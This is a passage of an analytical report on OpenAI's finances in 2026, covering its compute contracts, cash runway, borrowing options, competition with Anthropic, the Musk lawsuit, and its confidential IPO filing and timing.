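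The $1.4 trillion figure covered an open-ended period, while the $600 billion figure stopped at 2030, so the drop does not mean that OpenAI cancelled more than half of its contracts. The later increases are more informative because those figures probably cover similar years, and they suggest that OpenAI's plans grew by a quarter to two fifths within months.

These are some of the largest commitments:

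| Supplier | What OpenAI agreed to | Announced | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | More than $300 billion of data centre capacity | September 2025 | About five years |
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of systems | September 2025 | In stages from 2026 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | October 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | $138 billion of cloud services | November 2025 and February 2026 | Eight years for the latest $100 billion |
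| SB Energy (SoftBank) | Leases in Ohio, with Nvidia guaranteeing up to $105 billion of lease and power payments | August 2026 | 20 years for each lease |

The Nvidia plan began as a letter of intent, which normally does not oblige either side to go ahead. The Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon deals are contracts to buy. A lease is also binding, and Nvidia's guarantee would have little purpose if OpenAI's affiliate were free to abandon the Ohio site.

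It is less clear how much of the $750 billion OpenAI is legally bound to spend. 金融界 described it as planned spending, while *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) described it as the cost of agreements. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon come to $688 billion, but some of that falls after 2030. OpenAI also renegotiated with Microsoft in April, so the $250 billion Microsoft contract may have changed.

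A public S-1 from OpenAI would help settle the matter, but its draft is still confidential. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mills noted, disclosed $518 billion of future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations.

If revenue is lower than expected, OpenAI could drop a plan within weeks, but it would have to keep paying under a binding contract or persuade the supplier to change it.

### How long would the cash last?

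OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to The Information. The calculation below estimates when that cash would run out if OpenAI raised no more money, with and without Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Amazon has since paid, so the second column shows what would have happened without that money.

| | With Amazon's $35 billion | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
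| Cash at the end of September 2026 | $100 billion | $65 billion |
| SoftBank's payment on 1 October | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Burn, October to December 2026 | −$14 billion | −$14 billion |
| Burn in 2027 | −$40 billion | −$40 billion |
| Cash at the end of 2027 | $56 billion | $21 billion |
| Cash runs out, at $64 billion a year | November 2028 | April 2028 |

The calculation makes these assumptions:

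- OpenAI had exactly $100 billion in September, and Nvidia and the smaller investors had paid in full by then.
- The burn from April to December 2026 was the same in each quarter. It probably rose, which would bring the dates forward slightly.
- The five-year burn is still $278 billion. Taking away $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion, or $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030.
- OpenAI borrows nothing, sells no more shares and can spend its last dollar. In practice it would need to raise money well before then.

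The starting figure may be too low. A source told Forlini in December that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That probably includes $11 billion from a new private round, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported as complete in November. If the rest is all cash, the money would last until early 2029.

The forecast for 2027 revenue matters more. Suppose revenue doubles to $70 billion instead of tripling to $105 billion, and spending stays at $145 billion. OpenAI would have $35 billion less, the same as if it never received Amazon's conditional money. Its cash would run out in April 2028. If revenue stayed at $50 billion for the whole year, the cash would be almost gone by the end of 2027.

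So the March round gave OpenAI enough money for about two years. This supports what Friar told staff in August, that the $122 billion gave the company flexibility about when to list (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). But the round does not cover the plan to 2030. By the end of September OpenAI had burned about $31 billion of the $278 billion, and it had $110 billion to put towards the rest once SoftBank had paid. Even if all its forecasts proved correct, it would still have to find about $137 billion, more than the whole March round.

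### Paying without selling shares

Borrowing the $137 billion would avoid dilution, and OpenAI plans to use the debt markets. However, it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to the Financial Times report that Dina cited. The $4.7 billion credit facility it arranged in March would cover about five weeks of this year's cash burn.

A large loan might cost OpenAI around 9% a year, the rate on SoftBank's recent dollar bonds, or possibly more, since SoftBank has listed Arm shares it can sell. At 9%, OpenAI would pay about $12 billion a year in interest on $137 billion, more than its revenue in the third quarter. Unlike shareholders, lenders can also force a company into bankruptcy if it stops paying.

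Suppliers can help by letting OpenAI pay later or by taking on part of its risk, as Nvidia did with its guarantee in Ohio. But a guarantee gives OpenAI no cash, and a supplier that already owns OpenAI shares and depends on its orders will be willing to take on only so much more risk.

OpenAI already relies heavily on partners who own the data centres. The partner pays for the land, buildings and often the chips, and OpenAI pays rent or cloud fees once the capacity is ready. Without the partners' upfront spending, OpenAI would need far more than $137 billion. But the rent has to cover the partner's own financing costs and profit, so OpenAI may well pay more in the end. A 20-year lease also resembles debt, because the payments continue even if the tenant's customers leave.

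Advertising would bring in money that OpenAI never has to repay. A pilot in ChatGPT reached $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, by March, and $1 billion by the end of August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. That is very fast growth from a small base, and advertising is a good way to earn something from the roughly one billion people who use ChatGPT without paying. But $1 billion is only about eight days' burn at this year's rate. Another tenfold increase would cover a quarter of the burn OpenAI expects in 2027, and its revenue forecast for that year presumably already includes some growth in advertising.

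None of these sources could easily replace share sales on the scale OpenAI needs, but together they could make those sales smaller. OpenAI could also spend less. According to 金融界, The Information suggested that its cash burn might force OpenAI to reconsider which parts of its business to favour. Its consumer device and its own chip would presumably be easier to delay than payments it has promised to a cloud company.

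### Does more compute pay for itself?

OpenAI says that spending on compute creates the revenue to pay for it. More compute lets the company train better models and serve more people. Better models attract more paying customers, whose money buys more compute. OpenAI called compute its strategic advantage when it announced the March round.

Friar gave the best evidence for this in a January blog post, which LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* summarised. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and its annualised revenue from $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled, so revenue per gigawatt was about $10 billion in both years.

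Two years is a short record, and the causation could run either way. A company that wins customers has to rent more servers for them, so capacity would track revenue even if extra compute attracted no customers. Friar's comparison also leaves out costs. Between the end of 2025 and November 2026, annualised revenue more than doubled, but yearly cash burn is on course to more than quintuple.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that the early years of such a plan should look like this, because it has to pay to develop models and reserve capacity before it can sell anything that depends on them. If the plan works, revenue should later rise much faster than spending. The first big test is 2027, when OpenAI expects revenue to triple and spending to nearly double.

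#### The missed targets

OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users by the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI could file confidential IPO paperwork within days*. The Decoder did not report the size of the misses, so it is hard to know how much they matter. OpenAI later raised its revenue forecast for the year by about 16%, so any damage to revenue was temporary. The targets may have been very ambitious.

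The November shortfall is worse news for the company. Spending had accelerated in the second half of the year and OpenAI had just released a new model, GPT-6.2, so revenue should have been rising. The Wall Street Journal partly blamed the model's poor reception. Two flat months could be a pause, and OpenAI told Forlini that it was "still in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential. But they show that more compute can fail to bring in more revenue if customers prefer another company's model.

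#### Falling prices

The price of using leading American models fell by almost a quarter between mid-July and mid-August, according to a Silicon Data index cited by Benzinga. Cheaper Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were attracting cost-conscious customers, which pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models too, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026).

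After a 25% price cut, a company needs a third more usage to earn the same revenue, and the extra usage takes more compute. If all of OpenAI's prices had fallen by 25%, usage would have had to roughly double to produce its 49% revenue growth in the third quarter. The real increase was probably smaller, because many customers pay a fixed monthly subscription.

OpenAI has also gained from lower prices. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times listed "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for the company's recovery in the third quarter. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, told staff in July that heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool had received very high bills and started looking for an alternative, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's costs per request may be falling too, in which case lower prices need not reduce its profit. Cheap competitors are still a serious problem for the argument about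 compute, which relies on better models earning enough to pay for the next ones.

#### Anthropic's lead

Anthropic earned more revenue than OpenAI for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it earned $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion.

Part of the revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic comes from their different accounting methods. The $70 billion estimate, which was meant to apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI, was 40% higher than OpenAI's own figure. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 40% gives $14 billion, still $3 billion less than Anthropic's. This comparison is rough because the $70 billion estimate was unreliable.

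How the two companies account for partner sales cannot explain the difference in their losses. Anthropic counts the cloud company's cut as both revenue and an expense, so the cut does not change its profit or loss. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and positive cash flow of $2.6 billion, while OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, according to 杨.

Anthropic's prospectus shows a $42 billion loss for 2025. But the Financial Times found that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter alone was larger than Anthropic's total operating loss since its founding. At least two thirds of Anthropic's $42 billion loss must therefore have come from something other than running the business.

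The comparison suggests that demand for AI is strong and that a leading developer can grow quickly without losing more than a dollar per dollar of revenue. Some of the difference probably comes from OpenAI's choice to serve a huge number of free users and to develop hardware. Anthropic's position may also get worse. Mills pointed out that its reported second-quarter profit largely came before a series of computing deals that will cost it hundreds of billions of dollars.

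## How did OpenAI prepare to go public between March and June 2026?

OpenAI began preparing for an IPO before its March round had closed. The Information reported that month that the company had picked two law firms, Cooley and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, for a listing that could come within the year. Companies usually hire lawyers before banks because the early work is mostly drafting documents and checking contracts. Wachtell was already defending OpenAI against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and it also advised on the $122 billion round, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026).

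The report about the law firms relied on unnamed people. In May, neither OpenAI nor the two firms immediately responded to a reporter's questions about the firms' work, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Expands Roster of Top Law Firms for High-stakes Lawsuits, Deals* (2026).

### "Good hygiene"

Friar, the finance chief, told CNBC on 8 April that it was "good hygiene" for a company of OpenAI's size to act like a public company, according to *OpenAI will reserve portion of IPO shares for retail investors* (Babu, 2026). She gave no date for a listing. In another interview that month, cited by the Associated Press in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026), she gave the example that OpenAI was already measuring its revenue the way a listed company has to report it. A private company can benefit from doing that even if it never lists, so her remark is weak evidence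 of when OpenAI meant to go public.

Friar was more direct about why OpenAI might want to list. She told the Associated Press that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", which matters if computing power is a competitive advantage. She also thought a listing would give OpenAI credibility, because outsiders would check its balance sheet. That could help the company, which has no credit rating and plans to borrow.

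She also said that OpenAI would reserve some of its IPO shares for individuals. In the March round, it had hoped to raise $1 billion from the banks' clients and raised $3 billion. Individuals usually receive 5% to 10% of the shares in an IPO, though Musk was planning to offer them up to 30% in SpaceX's. If OpenAI raised the $60 billion that Reuters' sources had mentioned in October 2025, 5% to 10% would be $3 billion to $6 billion. OpenAI could therefore keep Friar's promise without finding many more individual buyers than it had in March.

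According to a report by The Information, summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026), Friar privately thought OpenAI was not organisationally ready to list in 2026, while Sam Altman wanted to do so as early as the fourth quarter. She had also reportedly asked whether slowing revenue growth could support $600 billion of spending on servers. Publicly, she told the Associated Press, "I want us to be ready," which also suggests that the company was not ready yet.

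### Musk's lawsuit

In April OpenAI also faced a trial that could have made an IPO impossible. Musk had sued in August 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He said he had given $38 million to a nonprofit that they then turned into a business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no conditions and that he had supported creating a for-profit arm.

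Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, which he accused of helping them, to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) put the sum at $134 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a CNBC figure of $180 billion. All three sums exceed the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March. The demand to dismantle the company was a bigger obstacle to a listing, since investors would have struggled to price shares in a company that a court might break up.

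The case failed because Musk sued too late. The Free Press Journal (2026) gave the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed on 5 August 2024, according to the Daily Journal, so the two periods began in August 2021 and August 2022. His lawyers stressed Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023, which fell within both periods. But the jury concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years before he sued. By August 2021, OpenAI had had a for-profit arm for over two years and had taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

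The trial lasted three weeks, and on 18 May the nine jurors reached a verdict in less than two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". He was right that the central accusation remained undecided, but time limits exist partly to prevent people from challenging a structure after others have invested billions of dollars in it.

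Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date when the deadline for suing passed was a question of fact, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Even if Musk won, the case would most likely return to the lower court for more proceedings, so the threat to a 2026 listing had become small.

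OpenAI still had other lawsuits to describe to future shareholders. Authors, comedians and news agencies were suing OpenAI for using their work to train its models. Musk's AI company, xAI, had accused it of stealing trade secrets and, in a separate case, of monopolising markets together with Apple. These cases could be expensive, but none was an attempt to undo the 2025 reorganisation.

### The reports of 20 May

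Two days after the verdict, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing to confidentially file a draft S-1, which the SEC reviews before the public can see it. According to Quartz's summary, OpenAI might file as soon as that Friday, 22 May, and was aiming to list as early as September. It was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had both sold OpenAI shares to their clients in the March round.

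Other news organisations published similar reports the same day:

- Two people told Isaac and Metz, in *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public*, that a listing could come as soon as September. They added that OpenAI was watching the stock market closely and that the timing of the filing was "in flux".
- Shetti and Biswas (2026), in *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing*, had one source, who also gave September as the earliest date.
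- One person told Bloomberg that OpenAI was aiming for the autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026).

The same few people may have spoken to several reporters, so the agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the plan. Its spokesperson said the company regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options" and that its focus "remains on execution".

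The reporters were right about the filing, which OpenAI announced 19 days later. They had less evidence for the September date, because the company could not set one until the SEC had reviewed its draft.

### How a US IPO works

A large company usually goes public in six steps:

1. **Draft.** The company sends the SEC a draft S-1, which describes its business, accounts, main shareholders and risks. Since March 2025 the first draft has not had to name the underwriters, the banks that will sell the shares, according to Skadden's *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (2025). A company can therefore start the review before it formally hires them.
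2. **Comments.** SEC staff write back with questions, usually after about four weeks. They check whether the company has told investors what they need to know, and they don't judge whether the shares are a good investment. The company answers with a revised draft, and there are often several rounds.
3. **Public filing.** The company publishes its S-1 at least 15 days before the roadshow.
4. **Roadshow.** Executives and bankers meet large investors, typically for a week or two. The banks collect orders, which show how many shares investors would buy and at what price.
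5. **Pricing.** The company and the banks agree on a final price, usually the evening before trading starts. The SEC declares the registration effective, and the banks buy the shares at a small discount and resell them to investors.
6. **Lock-up.** Existing shareholders promise the banks not to sell for a period, often 180 days. The SEC does not require this.

The lock-up would matter a great deal for OpenAI. If OpenAI sold $60 billion of new shares at its March valuation of $852 billion, existing owners would hold about 14 times as many shares as the IPO's buyers. Without a lock-up, even a small fraction of those owners could push the price down by selling all at once.

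The 15-day rule gives investors time to read the S-1 before anyone tries to sell them shares. It comes from the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), which opened private review to companies of any size. Before then, generally only companies with annual revenue below about $1 billion could use it, according to JD Supra. OpenAI's revenue was more than $13 billion in 2025, so it relies on the 2017 policy. The SEC loosened other parts of the process in March 2025 but kept the 15 days, according to KPMG. The rule still applied when OpenAI filed.

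The company must also publish its first draft and every revised one, as the law firm WSGR noted, so investors can see what changed during the review. The SEC's letters and the company's replies come out later, at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*. People who buy shares in the IPO therefore can't read them before buying.

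A September listing was feasible under these rules. For its shares to start trading on 15 September, after a two-week roadshow beginning on 1 September, OpenAI would have had to publish its S-1 by 17 August. That was ten weeks after it announced the draft, which is probably enough time for two or three rounds of comments. It would also have had to notify Amazon by 4 August, because their contract required six weeks' notice of a listing.

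The schedule would have been tighter because the SEC generally wants the latest figures in an S-1 to be no more than about four and a half months old. Accounts up to the end of March would have gone out of date around 12 August, so OpenAI would have needed to finish its second-quarter accounts before publishing. A company that already closed its books like a public one could do that in six weeks, but Friar's reported doubts were about this kind of readiness.

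### What a confidential filing commits a company to

The public cannot read a confidential filing, and learns that it exists only if the company announces it or someone leaks it. Companies of OpenAI's size do not have the legal guarantee of confidentiality that smaller ones have, so the law firm WSGR advised them to request confidentiality under the SEC's Rule 83. Such a request gives the SEC grounds to withhold the draft if someone asks for it under freedom of information law.

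The company does not commit to selling any shares. It has to pay lawyers and auditors to prepare the draft, but it can stop at any point before the public filing without competitors ever seeing its accounts. Stopping unnoticed was much harder when a large company's first S-1 had to be public because, as Mondaq explained, its plans and finances became visible as soon as it filed.

A draft has no fixed expiry date, but its accounts become out of date. To keep the option of listing open, a company has to add new figures every few months and describe anything important that has happened since the last version. If it no longer wants to list, it can tell the SEC or simply stop sending revised drafts.

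Backing out after the public filing is more embarrassing. The company has to apply to the SEC to withdraw its registration, and the application is normally public. If the company does nothing and the registration hasn't taken effect after nine months, the SEC can declare it abandoned. The company's accounts stay on the SEC's website in both cases.

### The announcement of 8 June

OpenAI announced its filing on Monday 8 June, a week after Anthropic disclosed its own and while SpaceX was presenting its shares to investors. In a two-paragraph announcement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI said that it had "recently" submitted a draft, without giving the date, and that it was announcing this because "We expect it to leak".

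OpenAI had not decided when to list. It said "it may be a while because there are things we want to do" that would probably be easier as a private company. The filing gave it the option to go public sooner if that proved best.

OpenAI did not say what those things were. The same day, Altman published three broad goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. A company with goals like these might well prefer not to explain its spending to public investors every three months, though neither Altman nor OpenAI made that connection. But Friar had argued in April that public markets could supply more money. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision "a complicated set of tradeoffs".

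OpenAI's announcement was short because US law limits what a company can say about a coming share sale before investors can read its S-1. Lawyers call breaking these limits "gun-jumping". OpenAI relied on Rule 135, an exception that allows a brief notice with a few basic facts. According to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026), the limits had not changed for more than 20 years, and SEC chairman Paul Atkins had said two weeks before the announcement that he would welcome reform.

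Rule 135 does not let a company name its underwriters, so we can't infer anything from OpenAI not mentioning Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The rule does allow a company to give the expected timing and the amount it wants to sell, but OpenAI gave neither. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) noted that the number of shares was unknown.

The table separates what OpenAI had confirmed by 8 June from what reporters had learned from unnamed people.

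| Subject | What OpenAI confirmed | What unnamed people said | Who reported the unnamed sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law firms | Nothing | Cooley and Wachtell | The Information |
| Banks | Nothing | Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | Isaac and Metz |
| Filing | It had submitted a draft S-1 "recently" | It might file as soon as 22 May | Bloomberg Law |
| Listing date | Undecided | As early as September | Shetti and Biswas |
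| Valuation in an IPO | Nothing | Up to $1 trillion | Babu |
| Shares for individuals | It would reserve some | Nothing | None |

Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, repeated that a listing could come as soon as the autumn, but also reported the company's warning that it might be a while. These statements do not strictly conflict, because "as soon as" gives only the earliest date. The company's warning was the better guide, since OpenAI could have encouraged talk of a September listing but played it down, and the listing later slipped to 2027.

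## Did OpenAI want to list while AI valuations were high?

Sam Altman probably wanted to list while AI valuations were high, but Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reportedly preferred to wait. The company never gave high valuations as a reason for listing. Commentators inferred that motive from the timing, without seeing the draft S-1.

OpenAI was planning a 2026 listing before it closed the March round. On 30 January, when its latest valuation was $500 billion, Fortune (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was aiming for the fourth quarter. It had begun informal talks with banks and hired new finance executives. By May its valuation had risen by 70%, which made a listing more attractive but can't have prompted the plan.

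### What a higher price is worth

When a company sells new shares to raise a fixed sum, its existing owners give up a smaller stake if the price is higher. *OpenAI Is Laying Groundwork For A $1 Trillion September IPO* (Nayar, 2026) reported on 20 May that OpenAI might raise at least $60 billion. If it raised $60 billion at a valuation of $852 billion before the sale, it would be worth $912 billion afterwards, and the new shareholders would own 6.6% of it. If the valuation before the sale were $1.25 trillion, they would own 4.6%.

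| Valuation before the sale | Share of the company sold for $60 billion |
| --- | --- |
| $426 billion (half the March valuation) | 12.3% |
| $852 billion (the March valuation) | 6.6% |
| $1 trillion (the reported target) | 5.7% |
| $1.25 trillion | 4.6% |

A high price benefits the existing owners at the buyers' expense only if it is more than the company is worth. Suppose OpenAI is worth $852 billion, but investors put in $60 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. With the new money, the company is worth $912 billion, so the buyers' 4.6% stake is worth about $42 billion. The existing owners gain the $18 billion that the buyers lose. If OpenAI is in fact worth $1.25 trillion, buyers at that valuation get what they paid for, and selling at a valuation of $852 billion would cost the existing owners $26 billion.

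Every seller wants a good price, but a company is being opportunistic if it hurries to sell because it thinks the price is too high or will soon fall.

### Selling before prices fall

The simplest argument for listing in 2026 was that a company expecting to sell shares eventually should sell them soon, because investors were paying very high prices for AI companies and those prices might not last.

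Several commentators made versions of this argument. After the Musk verdict in May, *Who will win the AI IPO race between SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI?*, by Joel Mathis in The Week, quoted the Financial Times as saying that all three companies hoped to "ride a wave of AI enthusiasm". An opinion article in American Bazaar (21 May 2026) pointed out that share indices were near record highs even though ten-year US government bonds yielded more than 4.65% and oil cost almost $100 a barrel. High bond yields usually pull share prices down, because investors can earn more without taking risks. The article predicted that AI shares would fall once the companies had to publish their accounts.

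On 9 June, Bloomberg published an explainer, *Can the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs Live Up to Expectations?* (Lipschultz, 2026). It gave two reasons for going public at that point: the companies could expect "insatiable demand" for their shares, and they wanted to raise as much money as they could.

The price was certainly demanding. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook worked out in June what OpenAI would have to earn to justify it. Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, assumed that shareholders want a return of 10% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

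- At 10% a year, $852 billion has to grow to about $1.37 trillion in five years.
- A buyer at that point still wants 10% a year. Growth provides 3%, so cash has to provide the other 7%.
- 7% of $1.37 trillion is about $96 billion a year, near the bottom of Rolfes's range of $95 billion to $105 billion.

OpenAI did not expect positive cash flow until 2030. To justify the March price on these assumptions, it would have to go from burning cash to producing nearly $100 billion a year almost at once. But someone who expects cash flow to grow by much more than 3% a year after 2030 could reasonably pay $852 billion.

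It is less clear that demand for OpenAI's own shares was high. Around early May, dcbeeeee's Substack post *Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs. One Pool of Capital* cited a Bloomberg report about a firm trading shares in private companies, which had contacted hundreds of institutions and found "not a single one willing to buy OpenAI". Institutions usually get 80% to 90% of the shares in an IPO, so their reluctance would matter a great deal. This was one firm's experience, and the banks' clients had put three times as much into the March round as OpenAI had hoped. But investors can be enthusiastic about AI without wanting OpenAI at $852 billion. Some of that enthusiasm was clearly going to its rival Anthropic, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion on 28 May.

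### Do companies time their share sales?

In *The New Issues Puzzle* (1995), Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter followed 4,753 US companies that went public between 1970 and 1990. Over the five years after listing, these companies returned an average of 5% a year to investors, compared with 12% for companies of similar size that had not sold shares. Loughran and Ritter attributed the gap to companies selling shares when investors are too optimistic about them.

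Ritter's more recent figures support the same conclusion. According to Invezz's *As Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI IPO hype builds, markets face liquidity questions* (2026), the average IPO between 1980 and 2024 trailed the market by 20 percentage points over three years. Companies valued at more than 40 times their revenue trailed it by 58 points. OpenAI's March valuation was 65 times its 2025 revenue but 36 times its annualised revenue, so it belongs in that group only if one uses the 2025 figure.

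Alon Brav and Paul Gompers objected in 1997 that the poor returns came mostly from small companies without venture capital, a description that doesn't fit OpenAI. Paul Schultz raised a more basic problem in 2003. Suppose one company lists and the market rises. Ten more companies then list, and the market falls. Ten of the eleven have done badly for their investors, although none of the companies saw the fall coming. Because more companies list after prices have risen, they can appear to time the market well even if they can't predict it.

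In *Market Timing and Capital Structure* (2002), Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler used the accounts of US companies from the late 1960s to the late 1990s to compare each company's market value with the book value of its assets in the years when it raised money. Companies that had raised money when their market values were high had less debt, and the difference was still visible a decade later. Baker and Wurgler argued that a company's mix of shares and debt largely results from its past attempts to sell shares at good prices.

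In 2006, Aydoğan Alti tested how long the effect lasts. Companies that went public in busy IPO markets sold more shares than those that listed in quiet ones, but the effect on their debt disappeared within about two years. This challenges Baker and Wurgler's claim that the effect lasts, but supports the idea that companies sell more shares when investors are keen.

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in *Rational IPO Waves* (2005) that many companies could list at the same time, at high prices, even if investors made no mistakes. In their model, private owners wait for good conditions before listing. A wave starts when investors will accept lower returns, when expected profits rise, or when people become less certain how profitable new companies will be. The last condition fits AI companies in 2026 well. Such uncertainty can raise a young company's value, because a small chance of enormous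 success adds more to its average outcome than a failure takes away.

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on US data from 1960 to 2002. IPO waves tended to follow high market returns and precede low ones. The model predicts this because investors who accept lower future returns pay more today and earn less later. But overoptimistic investors would produce the same pattern. In 2003, Michelle Lowry found that companies' need for capital and investors' mood both helped explain the number of US IPOs from 1960 to 1996.

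OpenAI therefore probably took share prices into account. But averages over thousands of companies don't show why OpenAI considered listing in September 2026, and none of these samples included an IPO of anything like OpenAI's size.

### Had OpenAI outgrown private investors?

Some commentators thought that OpenAI needed much more capital, that private investors could not supply it, and that the company therefore had little choice but to list.

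American Bazaar took this furthest, calling the listing "a mandatory fundraising lifeline" and arguing that private venture capital could no longer cover OpenAI's deficit, which it put at $14 billion for 2026. But OpenAI had closed a private round nearly nine times that size seven weeks earlier. The article also treated the filing as a sign of panic, because Altman had once told an interviewer he had "zero percent" interest in leading a public company. But Fortune reported that he cited OpenAI's need for capital in the same interview, so the filing was hardly a sudden reversal.

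Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm EMARKETER, made the argument more carefully on 8 June, the day OpenAI announced its filing. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI did not have "a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needed to cover its costs.

A listing would let OpenAI gradually sell more shares on the open market after its IPO, which it couldn't do as a private company. Around the start of June, Google's parent, Alphabet, announced plans to issue $80 billion of stock, half of it this way. Lipschultz expected a listing to make later borrowing and share sales cheaper and quicker. Judged by IPOs alone, the private market looked like the bigger source of money. Lipschultz noted that OpenAI's March round was larger than any IPO in history, and according to dcbeeeee, all US IPOs in 2025 raised $47.4 billion between them.

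Private investors had already put a great deal of money into a few companies. The investment adviser Cambridge Associates calculated that five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, received more than 80% of US venture funding in the first quarter of 2026. Three of OpenAI's business partners had supplied 90% of its March round, and they could not keep doubling their investments forever.

So OpenAI had a good reason to list at some point, but it did not have to list in September 2026. In February it had forecast that it would burn $25 billion in cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, a total of $82 billion. The March round was due to bring in $87 billion even without Amazon's conditional money, and OpenAI already had some cash. Rolfes (2026) made a similar point that July in *Waiting for $1 Trillion*, arguing that people who thought OpenAI's spending promises determined the listing date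 were confusing commitments spread over many years with the cash it would burn in a single year.

### The race with Anthropic

If investors have only so much money for new shares in a year, the company that sells first faces the least competition for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted tens of billions of dollars from the same investors, so by this argument OpenAI should have tried to list first.

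In February the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *SpaceX, OpenAI & Anthropic IPOs*, put the three companies' combined value at $2.9 trillion. If they sold the usual proportion of their shares in IPOs, investors would have to provide $432 billion to $576 billion, about as much as all US IPOs had raised in ten years. The companies planned to sell much less than that. In May dcbeeeee estimated that they wanted to raise $200 billion to $240 billion, more than four times what all US IPOs raised in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by 7 June OpenAI and Anthropic were each looking to raise $60 billion.

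People on Wall Street disagreed about whether investors had enough money to buy the new shares. On 2 June the CNBC host Jim Cramer asked whether the market had "$500 billion in spare change", counting Alphabet's share sale and a possible one by Amazon. A Bank of America survey cited by Invezz showed that fund managers held less than 4% of their portfolios in cash, the lowest level since early 2024. A week later the chief executive of Databricks, a data software company considering its own IPO, told Bloomberg that it was "a terrible year to go public", according to Semafor.

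Ed Yardeni of Yardeni Research thought these fears were exaggerated. The three IPOs would raise about $200 billion, while listed US shares were worth $75.6 trillion. US companies had sold about $232 billion of new shares in the past year and more than $450 billion in 2021.

Yardeni's comparison with 2021 is more useful, because most of the $75.6 trillion is already invested in other shares. If ordinary share sales stayed at $232 billion, the three IPOs and Alphabet's $80 billion would bring the year's total to $512 billion, which is large but possible, and somewhat above the 2021 figure. Investors can also sell Nvidia or Microsoft shares to buy OpenAI's, so the money available for new shares is not fixed. Companies that list later may get a lower price rather than find no buyers.

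Index funds might even have created a shortage of shares. These funds have to buy the companies in the index they follow, and the main index providers were considering rules to admit very large new listings sooner. Dcbeeeee cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the funds would have to buy $24 billion to $48 billion of shares almost immediately. Because the three companies planned to sell only a small fraction of their shares, Yardeni worried more about "forced buying colliding with a very limited supply" than about a lack of money. A shortage would help whichever company was selling, whether it listed first or last.

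#### Who sets the price?

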